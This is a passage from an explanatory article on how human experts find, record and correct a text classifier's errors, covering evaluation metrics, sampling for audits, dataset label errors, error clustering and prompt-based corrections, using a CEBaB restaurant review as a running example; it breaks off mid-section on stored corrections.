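# Correcting a text classifier's errors with human experts: prompting, fine-tuning and concept-level intervention

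## What a misprediction is and where it can be corrected

A text classifier is a program that gives a document one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam for an email, urgent or routine for a patient's message, or one to five stars for a restaurant review. Organisations use classifiers when they have more documents than their staff can read, and every classifier mislabels some of them. Someone who knows the subject can often see that a label is wrong, and sometimes why. What that person can do about it depends on how the classifier gets from the text to the label.

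### From text to label

Most classifiers built for a single task have two parts. The encoder, a neural network, turns the text x into a vector z, a list of several hundred numbers. A final layer then multiplies those numbers by weights to produce one score per label (five scores for star ratings), and the label with the highest score is the prediction. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known encoder. Developers usually take an encoder that has already learned from a large body of general text and fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of their own task, which changes its weights until the scores mostly agree with the labels. The numbers in z have no names, so nobody can find the one that stands for food, for example.

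The alternative is to ask a general-purpose language model for the label. *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025) contains a typical prompt, which tells the model to rate a restaurant review with an integer from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive), shows one review with its rating, then supplies the new review and leaves the rating blank. The model generates text, and software has to find the label in it, which can also introduce errors. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had language models judge whether patients' cases were emergencies, let them answer in free text, and searched the answers for keywords such as those for urgent care. A keyword search can give an oddly worded answer the wrong label.

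Fine-tuned encoders, the older design, still work well when the list of labels is fixed. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared fine-tuned encoders, including BERT, with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets. The encoders matched or beat the language models in accuracy and ran much faster and more cheaply. Both language models now have stronger successors, so the accuracy comparison may have changed. The accuracy of prompted models also varies a good deal from task to task. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), GPT-5.1's accuracy ranged from 71 to 95 percent, depending on the dataset and the prompt.

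### A four-star review with five stars

A misprediction is a case where the classifier's label differs from the label judged correct. It becomes a flagged case once a person or an automatic check identifies it.

A misprediction is a departure from a human judgment, and people can disagree about the right label. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them, changing one aspect of the meal at a time, which gave 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers rated each text, and its label is the rating that at least three of them chose. One review calls the food average and the service terrible. Three workers gave it two stars and two gave it three, so the label is 2. A classifier that predicts 3 has made a misprediction, even though two of the five workers chose the same rating.

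Tan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning-Free Accountable Intervention for LLM Deployment*, print another CEBaB review, of a place in downtown Phoenix. The reviewer likes it. It feels like New York, there is hip hop playing, the staff are "cool", the drinks run from coffee to wine and the beer is better than in most bars. The reviewer would come back and recommends it highly. The correct rating is 4 stars and the model gave 5. Their model, part of a self-correction method named CLEAR, also predicts four concepts, meaning properties of the text that a person can name and check:

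| | Service | Food | Ambiance | Noise | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | positive | positive | positive | unknown | 4 |
| Model's prediction | positive | positive | positive | positive | 5 |

"Unknown" means that the review expresses no opinion on that concept. The model got three concepts right but wrongly labeled the reviewer's opinion of the noise as positive, most likely because the review mentions hip hop. The mistake is understandable, because in a made-up example that Abraham and colleagues use to explain their labels, praise for a restaurant's music counts as a positive opinion of its noise. The Phoenix reviewer, however, mentions the music without quite praising it.

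Misreading a review's opinion of the noise changes the rating by less than a whole star on average. When crowdworkers rewrote CEBaB reviews to remove a positive opinion of the noise, the human rating fell by an average of 0.47 stars, and the rating from a fine-tuned BERT fell by 0.23. That is enough to change the rating of a review that is already near the border between 4 and 5 stars, as this one plausibly is.

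### Counting errors before and after a correction

Developers divide their labelled examples into three sets. They adjust the model's weights on the training set, use the development set to choose between versions and settings, such as when to stop training, and keep the test set for the final measurement. For CEBaB, Tan and colleagues used 1,755 texts for training, 1,673 for development and 1,685 for testing. Abraham and colleagues had put all rewritten versions of a review in the same set, because testing a model on near-copies of its training texts would overstate its performance.

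A fair test of a correction also needs held-out cases, which are labelled cases that nobody used to train the model or design the correction. If an expert reads fifty errors, writes a new instruction for the prompt, and tries it on those same fifty errors, the result shows little more than that the instruction fits the cases it was based on.

Accuracy, the share of labels that are right, is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. *Beyond the Star Rating* (2026) reports on classifiers that look for opinions about waiting times in restaurant reviews. Of 1,000 reviews, 838 were neutral, 84 negative and 78 positive. One simple classifier based on word frequencies had an accuracy of 85 percent but found none of the positive reviews and a fifth of the negative ones.

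Macro F1 shows this. For each label, precision $P$ is the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of documents whose true label it is that the classifier labels correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either one is low. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones. The waiting-time classifier has F1 scores of 0.92 for neutral, 0.32 for negative and 0 for positive, so its macro F1 is 0.41.

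The score also depends on how fine-grained the labels are. Abraham and colleagues' BERT reached a macro F1 of 0.70 on the five-star scale. They then dropped the three-star reviews and merged one and two stars into "negative" and four and five into "positive", so the Phoenix review no longer counts as a misprediction. The same kind of model reached 0.97 with these two labels.

A before-and-after comparison of macro F1 or accuracy still hides something, because a correction can repair some predictions and spoil others. Basu and colleagues tried to correct a language model that missed medical hazards by changing the values of concepts inside it. These are their counts for 132 physician-written cases, every one of which did contain a hazard:

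| Before the correction | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Right | 22 | 25 | 47 |

The correction rate is the share of originally wrong predictions that become right, here 17 of 85, or 20 percent. The disruption rate is the share of originally right predictions that become wrong, here 25 of 47, or 53 percent. The correction therefore reduced the number of hazards the model caught from 47 to 39.

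The correction rate $r$ is a share of the classifier's errors, while the disruption rate $d$ is a share of its right answers, which are much more numerous for a decent classifier. If accuracy is $a$, it changes by $r(1-a) - da$. At 80 percent accuracy, a disruption rate a quarter as large as the correction rate cancels the whole gain. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for an image classifier. Its edits corrected 41.08 percent of the errors and changed 2.67 percent of the right answers. About 3,750 images became right and roughly 1,090 became wrong, for a net gain of about 2,660.

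### Three places to intervene

The first place an expert can correct a misprediction is the input, by adding an instruction or a corrected example to a language model's prompt without changing the model. For the Phoenix review, the instruction might be that merely mentioning music is not an opinion about noise. Tan and colleagues object that the prompt's effect is uncertain, and that spotting the error and writing the prompt both require human expertise.

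An expert's corrections can also change the model's weights, through further fine-tuning on the flagged cases with their correct labels. The new weights change z for every text, including those nobody flagged. This broad effect is useful, but it also creates the best-known danger of fine-tuning, catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses earlier abilities as it learns the new cases.

The third place to correct an error, the concept layer, exists only if the classifier was built with one. In an earlier paper, *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) write the path through an ordinary classifier as x → z → y, where x is the text, z is the model's internal representation and y is the label. A concept bottleneck model adds a step, x → z → c → y, where c holds a value for each named concept, such as food or service, and the model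 computes the label from those values. In a concept intervention, an expert replaces a wrong value in c and the model reruns the last step. For the Phoenix review, that means changing noise from positive to unknown. When CLEAR's automatic procedure arrived at that value, the model predicted a rating of 4. According to *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), an expert can intervene this way only if they understand what the intermediate value means and can change it. The raw numbers in z don't meet the first condition. Most general-purpose language models lack a concept layer, so researchers look for concepts in the model's internal state and alter them while it runs, a technique known as activation steering.

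### The baseline: writing in the right answer

An expert who knows that the Phoenix review deserves 4 stars can replace the model's 5 with a 4 and go on to the next review. This is called a label override. It leaves the model unchanged and requires no training run or special architecture. If the expert is right, the override has a correction rate of 100 percent and a disruption rate of zero on the cases the expert has reviewed.

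That baseline is hard to beat, and published results do not always include the comparison. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues used human labels to point CLEAR to every incorrect prediction, and its macro F1 for CEBaB ratings rose from 81.30 to 82.06 percent. Replacing the wrong ratings with the test labels would have raised it to 100 percent. CLEAR is meant to work without anyone who knows the answers, so the small gain does not refute it. But when such a person is available, the method adds little on the cases that person has already judged.

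Concept labels can also leak the correct answer into a correction. Shi and colleagues took their concept labels from an object detector, which searched each training image only for concepts associated with that image's true class. If they labelled the test images the same way, part of their 41 percent correction rate comes from what is effectively a label override.

A more elaborate correction can still be worthwhile if concepts are easier to judge than labels. Someone may hesitate between four and five stars yet be quite sure that a reviewer expressed no view on the noise. CEBaB offers some support for this. By Abraham and colleagues' counts, about 12 percent of its texts have no majority for the star rating, compared with 0.8 to 1.9 percent for each of the four aspects. Some of that gap arises because three people out of five will agree more readily on one of three options than on one of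 five. Correcting concepts also means checking four aspects instead of one rating.

The other justification is that the correction carries over to unseen cases. A label override or a concept intervention on its own corrects only one case. If the expert sets the noise concept to "unknown" for the Phoenix review, the next review that mentions a playlist still goes through the same unchanged model. A new instruction or a round of fine-tuning applies to every later text, so it may correct other errors of the same kind.

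Feedback on one case can also help correct similar cases later. When asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3, an early large language model, responded as if asked for a word that sounds like it. *MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) stores the user's clarification and adds it to the prompt when a similar question arrives. In tests with simulated users, this raised accuracy substantially without retraining.

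It is difficult to decide which reviews count as similar. An instruction to ignore music when judging noise would correct the error on the Phoenix review, but it would produce the wrong noise value for Abraham and colleagues' made-up review, in which the diner praises the music. An instruction to ignore music that the reviewer merely mentions would work for both reviews, but only if the model can distinguish a mention from praise. Testing whether it can requires held-out reviews of both kinds.

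## Finding a classifier's errors and recording their causes

Somebody has already found the classifier's error on the Phoenix review. Suppose a website has 10,000 reviews and its classifier gets 5 percent of them wrong. About 500 ratings are wrong, and nobody knows which. To find some of them, the site draws a batch of reviews and has experts rate each one, if possible without seeing the model's answer. The experts compare their ratings with the model's and settle any disagreements between experts. For each error the model made, they record the correct label, the apparent cause and the concept involved.

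### Drawing the cases

The simplest batch for experts to read is a random sample. At a 5 percent error rate, 1,000 random reviews contain about 50 errors, so the experts read about 20 reviews for every error they find. They can also use the sample to estimate the overall error rate, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. Statistical models can also estimate an error rate from a language model's repeated judgments, but according to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), estimates from a labelled random sample require fewer assumptions.

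Experts can find errors faster by starting where the classifier is least confident. Most classifiers convert their scores into a probability for each label, and entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$, and a label with zero probability adds nothing. If the classifier puts 90 percent on five stars and 10 percent on four, the entropy is $0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 3.32 = 0.47$ bits. If it puts 50 percent on five stars, 40 on four and 10 on three, the entropy is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 1.32 + 0.1 \times 3.32 = 1.36$ bits. The predicted label is five stars in both cases. The maximum entropy for five labels is 2.32 bits, reached when all five are equally likely.

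Suppose the 1,000 reviews with the highest entropy have an error rate of 20 percent. Experts who read them will find about 200 errors, four times as many as the random audit finds for the same work. The other 300 errors are among the 9,000 reviews that nobody read. If the classifier gave the Phoenix review the 90–10 split, that review is probably one of them, because the classifier was confident in its wrong label. The 20 percent rate applies only to the high-entropy reviews, so to estimate the overall rate, the experts would also have to check a random sample of the other 9,000 and weight the two groups' error rates by size. If about 3.3 percent of that sample were misclassified, the estimate would be $0.1 \times 20\% + 0.9 \times 3.3\% \approx 5\%$.

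Confidence is sometimes a poor guide to errors. Researchers usually score an error signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested small language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the AUROC of the models' own entropy averaged only 0.59. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) points to one source of confident errors. Three confidence signals scored about 0.62 when questions depended on a definition that the model lacked, and between 0.46 and 0.56 when the missing definition gave a common word a new meaning. Confidence flagged errors well when the model was given the definition. A clinic that defines "urgent" differently from everyday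 use can therefore expect errors that mostly won't appear in a low-confidence batch.

A second model can catch some of these errors. Gorbett and Jana give the first model's answer to a second model and compute how improbable the answer is under that model. For a single-token answer, such as a star rating, their score is $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the second model gives it. This score raised the average AUROC on MMLU to 0.73. For one pair of models, AUROC rose from 0.50 with the first model's entropy to 0.90 with this score. On a set of trivia questions, though, the first model's confidence often worked better.

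The second model also has to differ from the first. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared a model with a more heavily compressed copy of itself, and their disagreement scored only 0.001 better than plain entropy. Even models from different companies share some mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on 46 difficult exam questions, GPT-4.1 and two of three Claude models picked the same wrong answer significantly more often than expected by chance.

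Disagreement between models also helps find texts that have no clear right answer. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three human coders label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They scored disagreement among the models as $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of models that answered yes. The score averaged about 0.08 on texts where the human coders agreed and about 0.25 where they split. A score of 0.25 is roughly what results when two of the 13 models dissent. They advise researchers to start with a small random sample and only then read the texts on which models disagree. The same order suits a classifier audit, because only the random sample can be used to estimate the overall error rate.

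Experts don't have to search for errors that users report, but complaints overrepresent errors that hurt someone who notices. A patient may well complain if the classifier marks an urgent message as routine, but probably won't if it marks a routine message as urgent. Complaints are therefore a reasonable guide to which errors do harm, but a bad guide to how often errors occur. They also include the model's answer, so a colleague has to remove it and mix the complaints with ordinary cases before an expert can judge them blind.

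### Judging the cases and settling disagreements

Hiding the model's answer is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), two experts judged whether short texts were consistent with their sources, each working alone on a shuffled list that showed neither the dataset's label nor the model's. They agreed on 76 percent of the cases at first and 93 percent after discussing their disagreements. Kappa, a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, rose from 0.49 to 0.85.

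Experts can judge a text themselves before seeing the model's answer, as annotators did in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say. Comparing the answers also exposed human oversights. For example, the model had labelled the speaker of an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a vegetarian, a label the annotators had missed.

A majority vote is a crude way to settle disagreements, since it can overrule the only person who spotted the problem. For medical answers written by AI, *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) treats the annotators' findings as candidates, and an adjudicator decides whether each error is real. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators rechecked their own labels and, in the same pass, sorted each disagreement by its source. Some disagreements came from an annotator's slip, some had two correct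 answers, and others followed from an earlier disagreement. For example, two experts might rate the Phoenix review differently only because they disagree on whether the hip hop counts as praise. In that case, they should settle the noise concept first, and they may then agree on the rating.

### When the reference label is wrong

Many teams skip the fresh judging and compare the classifier with the labels that came with a dataset. They then count a misprediction wherever the two differ, even if the dataset is wrong. Nahum and colleagues measured how often that happens. A group of language models relabelled 160 examples from each of four datasets, and the experts judged those where the models' answer differed from the original label. The last column follows from the other two:

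| Dataset | Models differ from label | Label is wrong | Share of differences where label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

Nearly half of the apparent errors were therefore errors in the labels. When the models were more than 95 percent confident in a different answer, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time. Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73 to 83 percent and lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder, from 76 to 73 percent. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) also found labeling errors in a smaller check. Annotators' mistakes accounted for 10 of the 35 "incorrect" answers from OpenAI's o3-mini and 13 of the 31 from GPT-4o.

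Both checks covered only cases where model and label differed, so they could not find errors that the two share. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) shows how common shared errors can be. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. Seven student volunteers checked all of it over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every document they rejected or were unsure of. About 10.5 percent of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5 percent for résumés to 31 percent for letters. The best published model matches the original labels 98.8 percent of the time, which is possible only if it reproduces most of the mistakes.

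The model could learn the wrong labels because they follow a pattern. The dataset came without definitions of its categories, and 84 percent of the "letters" that the team relabelled were memos. Automatic error detection that relies on a model trained on the same labels fails for the same reason, because the model gives the wrong answer with high confidence. Models that were never trained on the labels avoid this problem. Comparing many models can also help. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a statistical model of test questions and test-takers to flag suspect benchmark items, and 81 percent of the flagged items proved mislabelled or subjective, against 3 percent of the others.

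Some labels are disputed rather than wrong. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) examined models that detect sexism in Arabic comments, where the label is the majority view of three annotators. When the annotators split two to one, the models' error rate was 30 to 45 percent, not much worse than the one-third rate at which a randomly chosen annotator disagrees with the label. An expert who "corrects" such cases is partly teaching the classifier which view most of the annotators held.

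### Recording the cause

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) sets out a procedure for labelling with language models that follow a codebook, the written rules for each label. It starts with a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often documents with reference label $a$ received prediction $b$. For each cell with many errors, a reviewer reads five documents, or up to ten if the cause is unclear. If the written rule supports the reference label, the error is the model's. If the rule supports the prediction, or if similar documents have inconsistent labels, the problem is in the reference labels. If nobody can decide a case without inventing a new criterion, the label's definition has a gap.

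Such gaps are worth fixing before anyone changes the model. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague codebook with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the human coders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Labels from most recent models also matched the human coders' labels more closely, though two of the older, smaller models did worse with the longer instructions.

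For the Phoenix review, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model's rating | 5 |
| Correct rating | 4 |
| Source of the error | Model |
| Apparent cause | Treats a mention of hip hop as praise for the noise level |
| Concept | Noise: predicted positive, should be unknown |

The recorded cause is a guess, which the expert can test by deleting the mention of hip hop from the review and running the classifier again. If the rating stays at 5, the cause is probably something else. The expert should also record how the case was selected, because this will matter when the experts divide the cases.

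### From single errors to patterns

A correction is more useful if it fixes many errors at once, which is possible when the errors share a cause. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) calls these errors systematic, such as those caused by a sentence structure that the classifier always misreads, and uses "random" for errors with no common cause, such as novel misspellings. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) uses the terms differently. There, systematic errors come from ambiguity in the task and are largely unavoidable, while random errors come from the annotator and can be reduced.

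With a few dozen errors, an expert can sort the records by concept and read down the column of causes. Larger collections need clustering, in which a program groups similar items. *One note in three* (2026) applied clustering to written descriptions of 618 errors by AI systems that draft doctors' notes. The program put 563 of them into 17 groups and left 55 unassigned.

Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, automated the search for patterns in text classifiers and used the results to retrain them. Their method starts from a labelled validation set and has four steps:

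1. A program converts each text to a vector that represents its meaning and clusters the vectors. It keeps only clusters where the classifier's error rate is above its overall rate.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, reads examples from a bad cluster and writes a sentence describing what they have in common.
3. A second language model, Mixtral, checks which texts the sentence fits. If it doesn't fit more than 80 percent of the cluster and less than 20 percent of the texts outside it, GPT-3.5 revises it, up to five times.
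4. GPT-3.5 writes new training examples that match the description, and the classifier trains again with these added.

One bad cluster in AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, contained stories about a law against online child pornography, the regulation of internet phone calls, and cities building their own broadband. The first description of the cluster mentioned legal and regulatory challenges in technology, and the refined version added that the articles debate these issues.

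Menon and Srivastava tested the method on AG News, on TREC, where the classifier sorts questions into six types, and on the sentiment of tweets about Covid. These are accuracies in percent for DistilBERT, a small encoder, before and after adding 1,000 synthetic examples:

| Training data | TREC | AG News | Covid tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Plus imitations of the cluster's texts, no description | 78.0 | 80.7 | 48.1 |
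| Plus examples from the first description | 79.0 | 81.0 | 48.6 |
| Plus examples from the refined description | 79.2 | 83.4 | 49.1 |

The gains over the original classifier are large on TREC and AG News, but the descriptions account for only 1 to 3 points of them. The rest comes from adding examples that resemble the bad clusters, and some of it may be due simply to more data, since the classifiers started with only 1,500 to 4,000 training examples. Refining the descriptions may matter less with better language models. When GPT-4 wrote them, the refined versions did 0.4 points better than the first drafts on AG News and 1.5 points worse on TREC.

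Menon and Srivastava also used the descriptions to pick real, unlabelled texts for people to label. Picking the texts the classifier was least confident about mostly worked better, though the advantage shrank as people labelled more texts.

The descriptions seem to help people. In a study with 24 participants, those who read a description correctly judged whether a new text belonged with a bad cluster 79 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for those who saw only examples. An expert writing an instruction for a prompt needs roughly the same skill.

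People can also write the descriptions themselves. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam et al., 2024) showed 26 non-experts an image classifier's right and wrong answers side by side and asked them to complete a sentence about what the misclassified images contain. They took an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. Retraining with their phrases, such as "forest" for misclassified bird photos, raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percent on the group of images where the classifier did worst. On the bird photos, however, overall accuracy fell from about 96 to 84 percent.

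In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a program picks the cases it is least sure about, and a person says whether each one belongs to a pattern. On a dataset of toxic comments, the program learned to recognise one pattern with 86 percent accuracy from 250 of a possible 12,504 answers. The patterns were categories already marked in the data, so the experiment tested how few answers a program needs to learn a known pattern. Patterns based on the mention of an identity, such as Christians, were easier to learn than patterns based on readers' reactions, such as sadness.

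Other recent systems have a language model sort the errors. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), the model reads errors one at a time and adds a new type, with a short label and description, when no existing type fits. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) uses a model to build and revise a taxonomy of errors, and *Symbal* (2026) looks for recurring mistakes in image captions.

### Dividing the flagged cases

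Menon and Srivastava found their bad clusters in a validation set and then scored the retrained classifiers on the same set. The synthetic examples were therefore modelled on texts that were later used as the test, which probably makes the gains look larger than they are. To avoid this, experts should split the flagged cases into a design set and a test set before anyone designs a correction. They use the design set to write instructions, choose examples or fine-tune the model, and don't look at the test set until the correction is finished. *One Model, Two Precisions* used a similar split, selecting a disagreement score on one half of the questions and reporting the result on the other half.

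How a case was sampled is a good guide to whether it should be used for testing or design. The random audit belongs in the test set because its 50 errors resemble the classifier's errors in general. Its 950 correct answers belong there too, because measuring a disruption rate requires cases the classifier got right. The low-confidence batch can be used for design, except for the roughly 100 of its 1,000 reviews that will also be in the random audit. Those stay in the test set, which leaves about 900 reviews, with about 180 errors, for design.

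This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the test has only 50 errors, so if a correction repairs half of them, the margin of error on that 50 percent is about 14 points either way. Second, about 30 of the 50 lie outside the low-confidence group, so the test includes kinds of error that the designers may never have seen. Adding cases from complaints or from disagreement between models to the design set can show the designers some of these errors.

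Near-copies need to stay on the same side of the split, as they do in CEBaB. Larson and Leach found that 35 percent of RVL-CDIP's test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. The figure is 82 percent for product specifications, a category where companies reuse the same form. A pattern should still appear on both sides, so for the Phoenix error, each set needs its own reviews that merely mention music and others that praise it.

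Cases on which the experts never agreed should stay out of both sets, or at least out of the main reported figures. If a correction fails and someone reads the test errors to find out why, those errors become design cases, and the revised correction needs a new test set.

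## Correcting errors through the prompt

Once the flagged cases are split into a design set and a test set, an expert can start on the corrections. If the classifier is a prompted language model, the prompt is the easiest thing to change, because changing it requires no training run and the expert can write in plain English. The expert can tell the model that its answer was wrong, add flagged cases to the prompt as worked examples, write a rule, or store corrections so that a program can look up the relevant ones for each new text.

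### Telling the model that it was wrong

Suppose a language model rates the Phoenix review 5 stars, and the expert replies that this is wrong and asks for another rating. The model will probably answer 4, which is right. But it could reach that answer without using the review again, because 4 is the only rating next to 5.

When an expert tells the model that its answer is wrong, this reveals the correct label if there are only two. With five labels, four options remain, so a random guess among them is right a quarter of the time. Suppose the expert keeps replying "wrong" until the model gives the correct label. A model that guesses at random and never repeats a label corrects a share $m/(K-1)$ of its errors after $m$ rounds, where $K$ is the number of labels. With five labels, that is half the errors after two rounds and all of them after four. The disruption rate is zero because the expert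 never challenges a correct answer.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, compared real models with this kind of guessing. Earlier studies had reported large gains from asking a model to review its answer and improve it, but they had used the answer key to decide when to stop. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions with five options each. These are accuracies in percent:

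| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.8 | 82.0 |
| Two rounds of review, stopping when right | 89.7 | 85.5 |
| Two random guesses, stopping when right | 87.9 | 91.0 |
| Two rounds of review, no answer key | 41.8 | 80.0 |

GPT-4 did worse than random guessing would have. Without the answer key, both models were less accurate after trying to correct their answers than before. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this dataset often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them.

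Both models are long out of date, and later work is divided. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues the opposite, while *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports a "blind spot" in self-correction. Whichever paper is right about current models, if an experiment tells the model which answers are wrong, the model's corrections have to be more accurate than guesses. An expert who can mark an answer wrong can usually also supply the right label.

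Some apparent self-correction happens because the review prompt supplies information that the first prompt left out. In one earlier study, a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and the review step asked it to add any it had missed. Huang and colleagues added the word "all" to the first instruction, and GPT-3.5's first attempts then beat the earlier study's corrected ones. A criterion that an expert would mention in feedback to a classifier therefore probably belongs in the original prompt.

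Telling a model whether it labelled one text correctly may still help it label later texts if the feedback stays in the prompt. In *Memory Is All You Need*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2025) had models label 600 sentences from party manifestos as nostalgic or not. For 120 of the sentences, they told the model after each answer whether it was right, and gave the correct label if it wasn't. They then included that whole conversation in the prompt for each of the other 480. GPT-4o's F1 score, weighted by label frequency, was 0.79 with only an instruction, 0.84 with ten worked examples and 0.89 with the conversation. However, it reached 0.87 when the prompt contained only the model's own recent answers, without feedback, so the feedback accounts for a small part of the gain. The conversation also supplied correct labels for 120 sentences, compared with ten in the worked examples, so some of its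 advantage over them may come from having more labelled data.

### Adding flagged cases as worked examples

For the Phoenix error, a worked example is the text of the review followed by its correct rating, 4. If the model also has to label concepts, the example includes "noise: unknown". The model has to infer the reason for the rating from the example, and it could wrongly infer that bars playing hip hop deserve 4 stars. Adding a second example, where the diner praises the music and the noise label is positive, makes that mistake less likely.

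A prompt that contains only flagged cases misrepresents the task. If the classifier's usual mistake is to give 5 stars to 4-star reviews, the prompt will contain mostly 4-star reviews, and the model may start marking down reviews that deserve a 5. The expert should therefore include some cases that the classifier already gets right.

Hand-picked errors should also be compared with randomly chosen examples, which can improve accuracy on their own. Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Errors to Rules*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight classification datasets. Its accuracy averaged 80.3 percent with an instruction alone and 85.6 percent with 20 random labelled examples added. The average was the same when a program clustered the texts by meaning and chose 20 examples from different clusters. Adding examples therefore raised accuracy by about five points without anyone looking at the errors.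 But 20 examples can't always cover every label. One of the datasets, CLINC150, sorts requests to a virtual assistant into 150 types, so 20 examples show at most 13 percent of them.

The order of the examples can also affect accuracy. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Lu and colleagues that reordering the same examples can change accuracy by up to 30 points. That figure comes from much older models, and current ones may be less sensitive to order. An expert can check by shuffling the examples a few times and rerunning the development cases. If accuracy varies more between shuffles than it rose when the examples were added, the apparent improvement may be due to chance.

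### Turning errors into rules

A rule states the reason for a label, which the model would have to infer from an example. For the Phoenix review, the rule might read: "A mention of music is not an opinion about noise. Mark noise as positive only if the reviewer praises the music or the sound level."

Rules help most when many errors share a cause. TREC, the set of questions sorted into six types, puts questions about companies, schools and other organisations under "human beings", which the label's name doesn't suggest. In one of Cui and colleagues' runs, Claude put a question about a Japanese electronics company under "entities". That one error led to a rule about organisations that corrected the classification of more than 25 test questions.

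Compared with 20 varied examples, the prompt containing this and other rules raised accuracy on "human beings" from 89.9 to 95.4 percent, but lowered it on locations from 85.5 to 82.2 percent and on abbreviations from 91.1 to 86.7 percent. Overall accuracy rose by 0.7 points. On a hate speech dataset, Claude's accuracy rose from 68 to 88.6 percent in three rounds of rule writing, chiefly because of a rule that hate speech must both target people for their identity and dehumanise or threaten them. The same prompt also included a rule that profanity is not hate speech, which caused Claude to miss some gendered slurs.

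As rules accumulate, they start to conflict. The restaurant site may already have a rule that opinions about music count as opinions about noise, and a review that calls the playlist "something else" could fall under either rule. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a rulebook that settles such conflicts mechanically. Each rule either labels a text or abstains. If rules assign different labels, a fixed ranking of the labels decides between them, and if no rule applies, the text gets a default label.

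A language model also revises the rulebook after errors. When a rule applies to a text it shouldn't, the model rewrites the rule with an exception. When an error occurs because no rule applied, the model writes a new one. A program then searches for a small set of rules that maximizes macro F1 on validation cases, minus a small penalty for each extra rule. The search takes little compute because the program stores each rule's result for each text and can recombine the results without calling the model again.

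Zhou and colleagues tried this on predicting hospital readmission from discharge summaries. The rulebook raised macro F1 from 0.517 to 0.597. One of its rules predicts readmission for cancer patients who go home while their disease is unstable or under intensive treatment, with an exception for stable patients who have not started treatment. A doctor can read this rule and object to it. Because the labels are ranked, the rulebook always gives one answer, even when rules conflict. That answer can be wrong, so an expert should still read those cases.

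### Storing corrections and looking them up

A long rulebook goes into the prompt for every text, even when most of its rules are irrelevant. The alternative is to store each correction and retrieve it only for similar texts, as MemPrompt did with simulated users. Clavié, Soulié and colleagues tried this with real reviewers at Bright Network, a careers company, in *Towards Simple Hybrid Language Model Reasoning Through Human Explanations Enhanced Prompts* (2023). Their classifier decides whether a job advert suits recent graduates. When a reviewer finds an error, they write a short explanation of what was wrong with the model's reasoning. The system stores the explanation with two vectors, one for the advert and one for the reasoning.

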